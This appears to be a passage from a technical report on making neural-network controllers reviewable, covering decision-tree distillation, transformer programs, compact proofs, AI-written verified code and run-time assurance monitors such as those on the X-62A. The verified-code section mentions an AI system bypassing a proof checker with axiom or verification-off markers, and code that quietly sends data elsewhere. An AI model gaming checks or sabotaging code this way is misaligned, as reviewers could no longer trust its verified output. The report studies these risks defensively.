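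The solver found that when the ball was near the edge of the screen, the paddle moved back and forth and could miss it, although the tree had played perfectly in tests. The team added one question at the top of the tree that selects a safer action in that situation, and the solver then proved that the tree never loses. Each check took under five seconds. Nobody could repair an ACAS Xu network this way, because retraining changes nearly every weight. The original Pong network did not make this mistake, so the conversion had introduced it, but the team could not tell whether the network had other faults.

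A person can't easily read a tree with thousands of nodes, even though a solver can check it. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) makes this objection to VIPER, arguing that anyone can look up the rules that led to an action but nobody can work through a deep tree unaided. In *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, Ringer and Tokic (2026) cut parts out of such a tree, rerun it after each cut, and keep the cut only if performance is not appreciably worse.

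*Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (Farooq and Iqbal, 2026) extended the approach to groups of five to seven simulated drones that exchange messages. The trees had about 1,800 or 4,200 questions per drone, depending on the permitted depth, and chose the same action as the network 97.9% of the time. They met 16 of 18 properties, including a 1% limit on the probability of a collision.

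The drone result is weaker than the Pong proof. To keep the calculation manageable, Farooq and Iqbal examined the drones in pairs and estimated from 1,000 simulated runs how the others would behave. They calculated a collision probability of 0.41% for seven drones, with a worst-case error from these estimates of 1.68 percentage points. They conclude that the total would stay below 1%, but the two figures add up to about 2.1%. They also wanted to draw conclusions about the networks rather than replace them. Program and network disagreed on 2.1% of actions, or about four per drone in a 200-step run, so they had to rely on simulation to show that the results carry over to the networks.

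### Transformers that print as Python

A program that imitates a trained network loses some of what the network does. *Learning Transformer Programs* (Friedman, Wettig and Chen, 2023) avoids this by restricting a transformer, the design behind most language models, so that the trained model can be converted into Python code that computes exactly the same thing.

Weight-sparse models limit only the number of connections, but this method also limits what each part may do. The model stores information in named variables that never share space, which rules out superposition. Each attention component compares two variables according to a fixed table, then either copies a value from one matching position or counts the matches. The other layers are lookup tables. Early in training, each component can use a blend of several variables or rules. Training gradually narrows each blend to a single variable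 or rule.

Friedman and colleagues tested the method on seven small tasks, such as reversing or sorting a sequence, with inputs of at most 8 or 16 symbols. On five of them the programs got more than 99% of the symbols right. Accuracy fell on longer inputs, and in the hardest setting the programs were more than 50 percentage points behind ordinary transformers. The most realistic task was to label the names of people, places and organisations in news sentences of up to 32 words. Here the program did slightly better than an ordinary transformer, scoring 76.1 against 70.5 on a standard measure that combines missed names and false alarms.

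The programs are explicit, but they don't resemble what a person would write. A Python programmer can sort a list with a single command, but one of these programs, which sorts up to eight symbols, has about 300 lines, plus a table of weights that scores the possible answers. It is a collection of rules of thumb. For example, one component looks for a 1 when filling the early places of the answer and for a 4 when filling later ones.

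*What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs* (Lee, Oozeer and Quirke, 2026) shows both why having the code helps and how soon it becomes too long to understand. One program had to count how often each value occurs in a sequence of up to seven values. It passed every test, but when the input was seven copies of 4, it answered six each time. Lee and colleagues could see from the code that it had counted seven correctly, but its list of possible answers stopped at six because no training example had needed a seven. Random tests are unlikely to expose this error, since seven values drawn at random from a set of six are all the same only once in 46,656 tries on average.

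Five models retrained with added examples of larger counts all gave the right answer for every one of the 335,922 permitted inputs. Checking every input amounts to a proof, but it was feasible only because there are so few. For a related task, a solver took about 100 minutes to check inputs of length seven and did not finish length eight within eight hours.

The harder task of listing values by how often they occur took a program of more than 2,000 lines. Lee and colleagues traced individual mistakes through the code but could not work out the algorithm as a whole. The program got 83% of individual symbols right but only 16% of complete answers, and better training data raised the share of correct complete answers only to 58%. Forcing a model to make definite choices can also break a working model. One model for addition got 90.5% of answers right while it could still blend its options, but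 the program printed from it at that point got only 14.2% right.

### Recovering a program from a finished network

Other researchers leave training mostly unrestricted and look for the program afterwards. *Opening the AI black box* (Michaud, Liao and colleagues, 2024) presents MIPS, a tool for recurrent networks, which read a list one item at a time and keep a small set of numbers as memory. MIPS first searches for the smallest network that performs a task perfectly. It then records the memory's contents over many inputs and checks whether they fall into a few distinct clusters.

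In a network that adds two binary numbers, the memory formed four clusters, enough to store two bits. One is the current digit of the answer and the other is the carry. MIPS can then list what the network does for every combination of memory and input, and search for the shortest formula that fits the list. The result is the method that children learn at school:

```
carry = 0
for each pair of digits c, d (from the right):
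    answer digit = 1 if carry + c + d is odd, otherwise 0
    carry        = 1 if carry + c + d > 1, otherwise 0
```

Michaud and colleagues converted this program by hand into Dafny, a programming language with a built-in prover, and proved that the program adds any two ten-digit binary numbers correctly.

MIPS solved 32 of 62 tasks, all on lists of 10 or 20 numbers. It failed when a network's memory was too noisy to form clean clusters or held continuous quantities. The tasks it failed include finding the largest number so far and checking whether brackets balance. Some of the programs it produced are also hard to read. Its program for adding the last five numbers uses five variables with starting values such as 198 and 482, and a reviewer would need algebra to work out how it combines them. A person would write a program that stores the five numbers and adds them.

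MIPS does not work on transformers, but *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that does. It first translates a small transformer into a language whose operations mirror the transformer's own. This translation is exact if one of the model's internal scaling steps is simple enough, but its length grows exponentially with the model's size. The method then removes every part that makes little difference and replaces learned tables with simple operations such as "is equal to".

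The method often recovered short programs from models that also worked on inputs longer than those in training. It failed on models that did not work on longer inputs, which suggests that those models had not learned a compact rule. Huang and colleagues accept a program if it matches the model on at least 90% of inputs. Such a program is useful for finding out how the model works, but it could differ from the model on up to 10% of inputs, so a reviewer could not treat the two as interchangeable.

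### Measuring understanding by the length of a proof

A percentage of matching answers doesn't show how much of the network an explanation accounts for. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) proposed a stricter test. Running a small network on every input proves how accurate it is, but that proof is very long. Someone who understands the network should be able to prove nearly as good a result with far less calculation.

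"Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability" studies 151 small transformers trained to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The models all work in much the same way. Attention gives each number about 3.4 times as much weight as the number one below it, and the model then copies whichever number received the most weight. For 5, 60, 12 and 59, the 60 gets about 77% of the weight, the 59 about 23%, and the others almost nothing.

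| Proof | Operations | Values the explanation does not supply | Accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run the model on all 16.8 million inputs | 2⁴⁷ (140 trillion) | 2³⁰ | 99.92% |
| Check only inputs with at most three different numbers | 2²⁵ (34 million) | 2¹⁴ | 95.3% |
| Also use the way attention grows with the size of the number | 2²¹ (2 million) | 2¹³ | 70.2% |

The second proof relies on attention computing a weighted average. In the example, the largest number is 60 and the last is 59. If the model is right whenever the remaining places repeat a single number from the list, it must also be right when they hold a mixture such as 5 and 12, so the proof can skip the mixtures. It also computes only once the parts that many inputs share, and it requires about four million times less computation than running the model on every input.

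The third proof is shorter still but guarantees much less, because the explanation behind it is only approximately true. It leaves out small irregularities in the real models, and the proof has to assume that these combine in the worst possible way. Suppose the explanation leaves out 100 irregularities, each moving a score up or down by 0.1. If their directions are random, they typically add up to about 1, but the proof has to allow for 10. With more layers, this worst-case error can grow until the proof guarantees nothing. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation for why the errors cancel.

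They wrote these proof methods by hand for one tiny design. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) outlines how to automate the work with a second network, called a crosscoder, that splits a model's internal numbers into separate features. On a story-writing model with 33 million parameters, the approach gave a meaningful guarantee for single layers but not for the whole model.

Even a good result of this kind would not satisfy a safety reviewer, because the proofs concern average accuracy. With a guarantee of 95.3%, the model could still be wrong on nearly 800,000 inputs. But the method does expose explanations that sound convincing and leave most of what the model does unexplained.

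### Code that arrives with its proof

All these methods try to extract a program from a network that already does the job. Language models now offer another route, in which engineers write a specification and an AI system writes conventional code with a formal proof that the code meets the specification. Only the code goes into the product. Reviewers don't need to understand or trust the AI system, because a separate checker accepts or rejects the proof.

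*AlgoVeri* (2026), a set of test problems based on classical algorithms, divides a verified program into three parts: the implementation, the specification and the proof. In *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025), language models solved 82.2% of the problems in Dafny, 44.2% in Verus, which verifies Rust programs, and 26.8% in Lean, a language used mostly for mathematics.

Part of the gap between the Dafny and Verus results comes from overflow. Dafny normally treats integers as unlimited, so the procedure that averages two altimeter readings by first adding them would pass verification. In Verus, the AI also has to prove that the sum fits into the processor's number format. Flight software needs that proof too, so the lower Verus figure is probably the better guide to how the models would have done on flight software.

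Breen, Letson and colleagues (2026), in *AxDafny*, let the AI system revise its work each time the verifier rejects it. The system verified 725 of the 782 programs (92.7%) in an established Dafny collection, 6.5 percentage points better than the best earlier result of its kind. They also wrote 250 harder problems in the style of programming competitions and found that proving a program and passing tests measure different things. For example, a program can meet its specification and still be too slow, so flight software would also need a limit on its running time.

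These problems are small compared with an operating-system kernel, so the results don't show that AI systems could produce a proof like seL4's, which originally took about 20 person-years. If they could, they might help most when software changes. Verifying one small improvement to seL4 took a person-year, and engineers could make such changes much more freely if AI systems repaired the proofs.

### What people still have to review

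As with seL4, somebody still has to check that the specification asks for the right thing, and even a short one can be wrong. Suppose engineers ask for a sorting procedure and write this in Dafny:

```
method Sort(a: seq<int>) returns (b: seq<int>)
  ensures forall i, j :: 0 <= i < j < |b| ==> b[i] <= b[j]
```

The second line requires the result to be in ascending order. A procedure that always returns an empty list satisfies it, and the checker will accept the proof. The engineers also have to require that the result contain the same items as the input:

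```
  ensures multiset(b) == multiset(a)
```

*Verified but Vacuous* (2026) is about failures in code that AI systems have written and verified. Dafny lets a programmer accept a statement without proof or switch verification off for part of a program, and an AI system could use either to get past the checker. These loopholes are easier to find than a weak specification because reviewers can search the text for the markers `{:axiom}` and `{:verify false}`.

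Engineers who hand the proofs to an AI system, however, lose one way of finding faults in the specification. On SHOLIS, constructing proofs led engineers to some of the most serious ones. AI systems may make up for some of this loss, but they can find a contradiction in a specification more easily than they can tell that it isn't what the engineers wanted.

A specification of the results may also leave a program free to do other things, such as sending a copy of its data elsewhere, so reviewers looking for sabotage would still want to read the code. They could use their existing methods, because each part of the program can be traced to a requirement.

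### Tasks without a short program

Conversion works best for networks that base their decisions on a few meaningful numbers. The Atari Pong tree received the ball's position and speed rather than the screen image. Farooq and Iqbal's trees matched the networks only 78.2% of the time when given the drones' raw observations, but 97.9% when given features that people had designed, such as the distance to the nearest target. Boeing's collision-avoidance network takes in a few distances, angles and speeds, and engineers can state how it should behave, so it would be a natural candidate for conversion.

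However, nobody can write a specification for recognising a runway in a camera image, so an AI system has nothing to prove its code against. There may also be no short program that does the task. Runways look so different from one image to the next that a program might need as many special cases as the network has weights, and a program that long would not be reviewable even in Python.

In other cases, such as ACAS Xu and the Collins cruising-altitude network, a conventional solution already exists, and engineers chose the network because it uses fewer resources. Replacing these networks with code would help only if the new program were also small and fast. An AI system might write such a program, and for ACAS Xu the lookup table would serve as its specification. In the runway system, engineers can convert the part that computes the steering into code, but the part that reads the image remains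 a network.

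## A reviewed monitor around an unreviewed network: the X-62A

Where no program can replace a network, engineers can keep the network and review only the parts that can overrule it. The network flies the aircraft, and a simple monitor compares its commands, or the aircraft's state, with fixed limits. If the aircraft is about to break a limit, a simple backup controller takes over. Engineers call this run-time assurance. It applies the idea of a trusted computing base to control, since the safety claim depends on the monitor and the backup but not on the network. The University of Illinois' *Attack-Resilient Simplex (ARSimplex) Architecture for Autopilot System* also uses "trusted computing base" for the part that monitors the untrusted components.

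The monitor's design doesn't depend on how the network works. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) points out that developers can therefore change the network without verifying the monitor again, and that a larger network doesn't make the monitor harder to verify. The paper adds that a monitor should increase confidence in a system, but that developers still need some confidence in the network itself.

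### The Simplex architecture

Lui Sha of the University of Illinois described the idea in a 2001 paper, *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. According to Crenshaw (2008), Sha's Simplex architecture combines two algorithms to get the safety of one and the features of the other.

In *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, Sha (2008) explains this design with a sorting example. Suppose engineers have proved a slow sorting program correct but can't verify a fast one. They let the fast program rearrange the items in a list, but not change, add or delete any. A small verified program then checks that the result is in order, which takes 999,999 comparisons for a million items, however complicated the fast program is. If the check fails, or the fast program takes too long, the slow one sorts the list instead.

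Control is harder, because often nobody can tell whether a steering command is correct. Sha's monitor only checks whether the backup could still recover after the aircraft carried out the command. If not, it rejects the command; otherwise it lets the command through, even if it is wrong. In his example, the Boeing 777, the normal control software is complex and highly optimised, while the secondary software uses 747 control laws that had been in service for over 25 years. The normal software should keep the aircraft within conditions the secondary software can handle.

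The complex software must also be unable to corrupt the monitor or the backup, or to deprive them of processor time. A kernel such as seL4 can provide this isolation, but reviewers then have to trust the kernel too.

The standards body ASTM International turned this arrangement into an aviation standard, F3269, in 2017. The first edition covered unmanned aircraft, and a 2021 revision extended it to aircraft systems more generally. The standard separates the complex function from the safety monitor, the recovery functions and the switch between them. An input manager checks the sensor data that the monitor uses. If these other parts have enough evidence behind them, the complex function can have less than its task would otherwise require. EASA does not accept this argument for neural networks.

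### Braking before a wall

The arrangement is sound only if the switch happens while the backup can still recover. Hobbs and colleagues illustrate this with a car travelling at 100 miles per hour, two feet from a wall. It has not hit anything yet, but no controller can prevent the crash.

Suppose a network drives a vehicle towards a wall at speed v, and the backup can brake at a rate a. The vehicle needs v² / (2a) to stop. At 20 metres per second, with brakes that slow it by 5 metres per second every second, that is 400 / 10 = 40 metres.

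A monitor that waited until the wall was 40 metres away could act too late, because it checks only at intervals. Suppose it checks every half second and the network can accelerate by up to 2 metres per second every second. If the wall is 41 metres away at one check, the monitor does nothing. By the next check the vehicle may be travelling at 21 metres per second, with 30.75 metres left and 44.1 metres needed to stop. If the monitor braked then, the vehicle would still hit the wall at about 11.6 metres per second.

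The monitor therefore has to assume the worst command the network could give before the next check. With T for the time between checks and b for the greatest acceleration, it can leave the network in control only if the distance d satisfies

d ≥ vT + ½bT² + (v + bT)² / 2a

The first two terms are the distance the vehicle could cover before the next check, and the last is the distance it would then need to stop. Sensor errors and a wet road increase the total further:

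| What the monitor allows for | Distance at which it must take over at 20 m/s |
|---|---|
| Braking alone | 40 m |
| Half a second of further acceleration | 54.4 m |
| Also errors of 2 m in distance and 0.5 m/s in speed | 58.7 m |
| Also a wet road, with braking reduced to 3 m/s² | 89.5 m |

If the condition holds at one check, the vehicle can still stop at the next, whatever the network does in between. The monitor then brakes unless the condition still holds. A reviewer can verify this argument without examining the network's weights. But the argument depends on the figures for braking, acceleration and sensor error, and on the wall not moving. Larger margins make the argument safer but the vehicle less useful, because a monitor set for wet roads would always prevent the network from parking near a wall.

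A fixed-wing aircraft can't stop in the air, so its backup has to bring it to some other safe state. Hobbs and colleagues suggest that it could fly in circles in clear airspace. The monitor then has to ensure that the aircraft can always reach such a circle.

### An F-16 that pulls up by itself

Run-time assurance already protects human pilots. In May 2016 a student pilot passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and his F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in under ten seconds. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) rolled the wings level and pulled up, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

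Auto GCAS repeatedly predicts the path the aircraft would take if it began a recovery immediately, and compares that path with a map of the terrain. It starts the recovery when the path, with a safety margin, would touch the ground. Starting earlier would be safer, but one pilot warned that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably make pilots turn the system off. The designers therefore measured when pilots felt they had to pull up. They counted an automatic recovery as nuisance-free if it started less than 1.5 seconds before it would be too late to avoid the ground.

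They also ranked preventing collisions below doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot. The system does not act during landing or refuelling, or when the aircraft is flying too slowly or its nose is too high relative to the airflow. It also does not act if equipment it depends on has failed, because faulty navigation data might make it roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground.

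These exceptions make sense with an alert pilot in the cockpit, but a network at the controls could bring the aircraft into the conditions they cover. For example, if it let the aircraft slow down too much, the ground-collision monitor would no longer act. Engineers would need another monitor for airspeed, and reviewers would have to check that the two never command incompatible manoeuvres.

### Learned agents in the X-62A

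The X-62A, also called VISTA, is a two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force Test Pilot School uses to test experimental flight software. Under DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme, learned agents began flying it in December 2022. In 2023, the programme led to the first dogfight between a human and an AI system, according to The Aviationist's *X-62 VISTA Begins Upgrade Program to Expand Autonomy Testing* (2025).

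The aircraft disconnects experimental software that exceeds preset limits and returns control to a safety pilot, who can also take over at any time. These protections allowed the team to fly agents that nobody had certified and to change them often. In April 2024 DARPA reported changes to more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software across 21 test flights. The line count doesn't show how often developers retrained the networks, but conventional certification could hardly have kept up with so many changes. DARPA also reported that the safety pilots had not needed to take over during the dogfights.

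The record supports only a modest claim about the agents. Even if no pilot had needed to take over on any of the 21 flights, the rate of necessary takeovers could still be as high as one flight in five, at 99% confidence. That calculation also assumes that all 21 flights tested the same software, but the software differed between flights.

Later tests gave the agents harder tasks. In May 2024 an AI-controlled F-16 carried Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall at more than 550 miles per hour while pursuing a crewed jet (Copp, 2024, *AI-controlled fighter jet takes Air Force secretary on historic ride*). In April 2026 agents used an infrared sensor to intercept airborne targets 27 times over eight flights (D'Urso, 2026, *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod*). Parallel tests covered an outside developer's agent and improved rules to keep autonomous aircraft within limits set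 by the user (Kohler, *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*). In October, InternetUA's *Американський винищувач із ШІ готують до нових випробувань* (2026) reported more than 30 proposals for further X-62A research, although the organisers had planned to choose only three scenarios for flights in fiscal years 2027 and 2028.

The work has also spread to ordinary F-16s. DARPA (2026) describes a kit that lets an agent fly one without changing the jet's core software. A pilot can switch between human and AI control. The longer-term aim is for pilots to command teams of uncrewed aircraft.

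Uncrewed aircraft would lose the important protection of a safety pilot, who can react to a danger that nobody thought to write into the monitor. A coded backup could not fully replace the pilot, because it responds only to the conditions its designers chose. Pilots are slower than software, though, and at 550 miles per hour an aircraft covers nearly 500 metres in the two seconds a pilot might take to notice a problem and respond. The X-62A flights are therefore good evidence that unreviewed agents can practically be tested with monitors and pilots together, but much weaker evidence about monitors alone.

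### The "keep alive" device

The Department of the Air Force suggests a much simpler monitor in its manual on nuclear weapon software. Designers can put a small device between the main processor and a critical function. The processor regularly sends it a "keep alive" message, and the device deactivates all critical functions if the messages stop for a set time. With a limit of half a second, its whole program might be:

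```
every 10 milliseconds:
    if keep_alive_received:  silence = 0
    else:                    silence = silence + 10
    if silence >= 500:       deactivate critical functions
```

A reviewer can check this in minutes. If the device and its connections work, a processor that crashes and stops sending signals can't leave a critical function active for much more than half a second. Designers then don't have to prove as much about the reliability of the operating system and device drivers.

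The device needs no skilled backup because switching off is safe, at least until a launch or release, after which there is nothing left to switch off. The Air Force considers the approach suitable for authorisation and for prearming, the reversible consent at the start of a mission.

Reviewing the device does not rule out a processor that malfunctions but keeps sending messages. If a timer sends them automatically, they may continue after the main program has frozen. Even if the main program sends each message itself, it could send an unauthorised prearm signal and a regular "keep alive" message in the same cycle. Reviewers still have to examine the main software for errors and sabotage that could produce an unauthorised prearm signal.

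The Air Force would not allow an arrangement like the X-62A's for nuclear critical software. Developers may continuously update software that can't affect critical signals, but the nuclear critical software must not accept data or commands from it. An agent that changed between flights could receive status information over a one-way link, but it could not send commands back, even if a monitor checked them.

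### Safety nets for collision avoidance

In the safety nets that Christensen and colleagues built for collision-avoidance networks, the reviewed part comes before the network. The program checks its saved corrections first, so no monitor has to evaluate the network's output or predict whether a backup can still recover.

The accuracy figures in their August 2026 study imply about 7,500 corrections among 2.2 million states for the horizontal system, and about 810,000 among 36 million for the vertical one. The correction tables are larger than necessary because the developers chose a format that is easy to audit. They estimate that a more compact format would shrink the vertical system from 223 MiB to about 20 MiB. Both systems took less than 0.05 milliseconds to produce an advisory on a desktop processor, and an aircraft needs only about one advisory a second.

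The guarantee of correct advice covers only the listed states. Real aircraft are usually between them, and rounding to the nearest one introduces an error. The horizontal table has 41 values for the intruder's bearing. If they are evenly spaced, they are 9 degrees apart, and rounding can shift the bearing by up to 4.5 degrees. For an intruder 10,000 feet away, that is a sideways error of nearly 800 feet. Interpolating between neighbouring states reduced this problem in the original tables, but the safety nets do not interpolate.

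An earlier safety net, by Mathieu Damour and colleagues, covered the space between the points. They divided the possible encounters into 304,000 boxes and used formal verification tools to check the network's advice throughout each box. The safety net handled any box where the tools could not confirm the advice. This guarantee is stronger, but the verification covered only one time step and one fixed speed for each aircraft. Christensen and colleagues leave extending their own guarantee to continuous ranges for future work.

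### What a monitor cannot check

A monitor can protect only a property that engineers can state and that its sensors can measure in time. Sha gives the example of a hospital pump that lets patients give themselves morphine. The pump can keep a patient from taking too much by limiting the dose per hour, but it can't measure whether the patient is in pain.

Aircraft have many properties of the first kind, such as altitude, speed and distance from forbidden airspace. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that run-time filters for vehicles mostly deal with things like collisions and the edges of the road. It extends the checks to whether a command leaves the vehicle able to reach its checkpoints, avoid restricted areas and stay within its remaining budget. These checks are broader, but engineers can still write each of them down and compute the answer.

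During an infrared intercept, a monitor can keep the X-62A at a safe distance from the other aircraft, but it can't tell whether the agent has chosen the right one. On an armed aircraft, a monitor could block any weapon release outside a permitted area or without a person's consent. To notice a mistaken target within that area, it would need its own way of recognising targets. If it used a second network, reviewers would again have to judge a network they can't read, and both networks might make the same mistake. Sha's approach to control doesn't help either, because no backup can undo a strike on the wrong target.

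Other sensors can sometimes confirm a warning, but not always soon enough. In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported five American missiles after its satellites mistook sunlight reflected from clouds for launches. A monitor that checked the report's format would have found nothing wrong. Ground radar could have shown that there were no missiles, but only minutes later, when real ones would have risen above the horizon. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, had to decide before then, and reported the warning as a false alarm.
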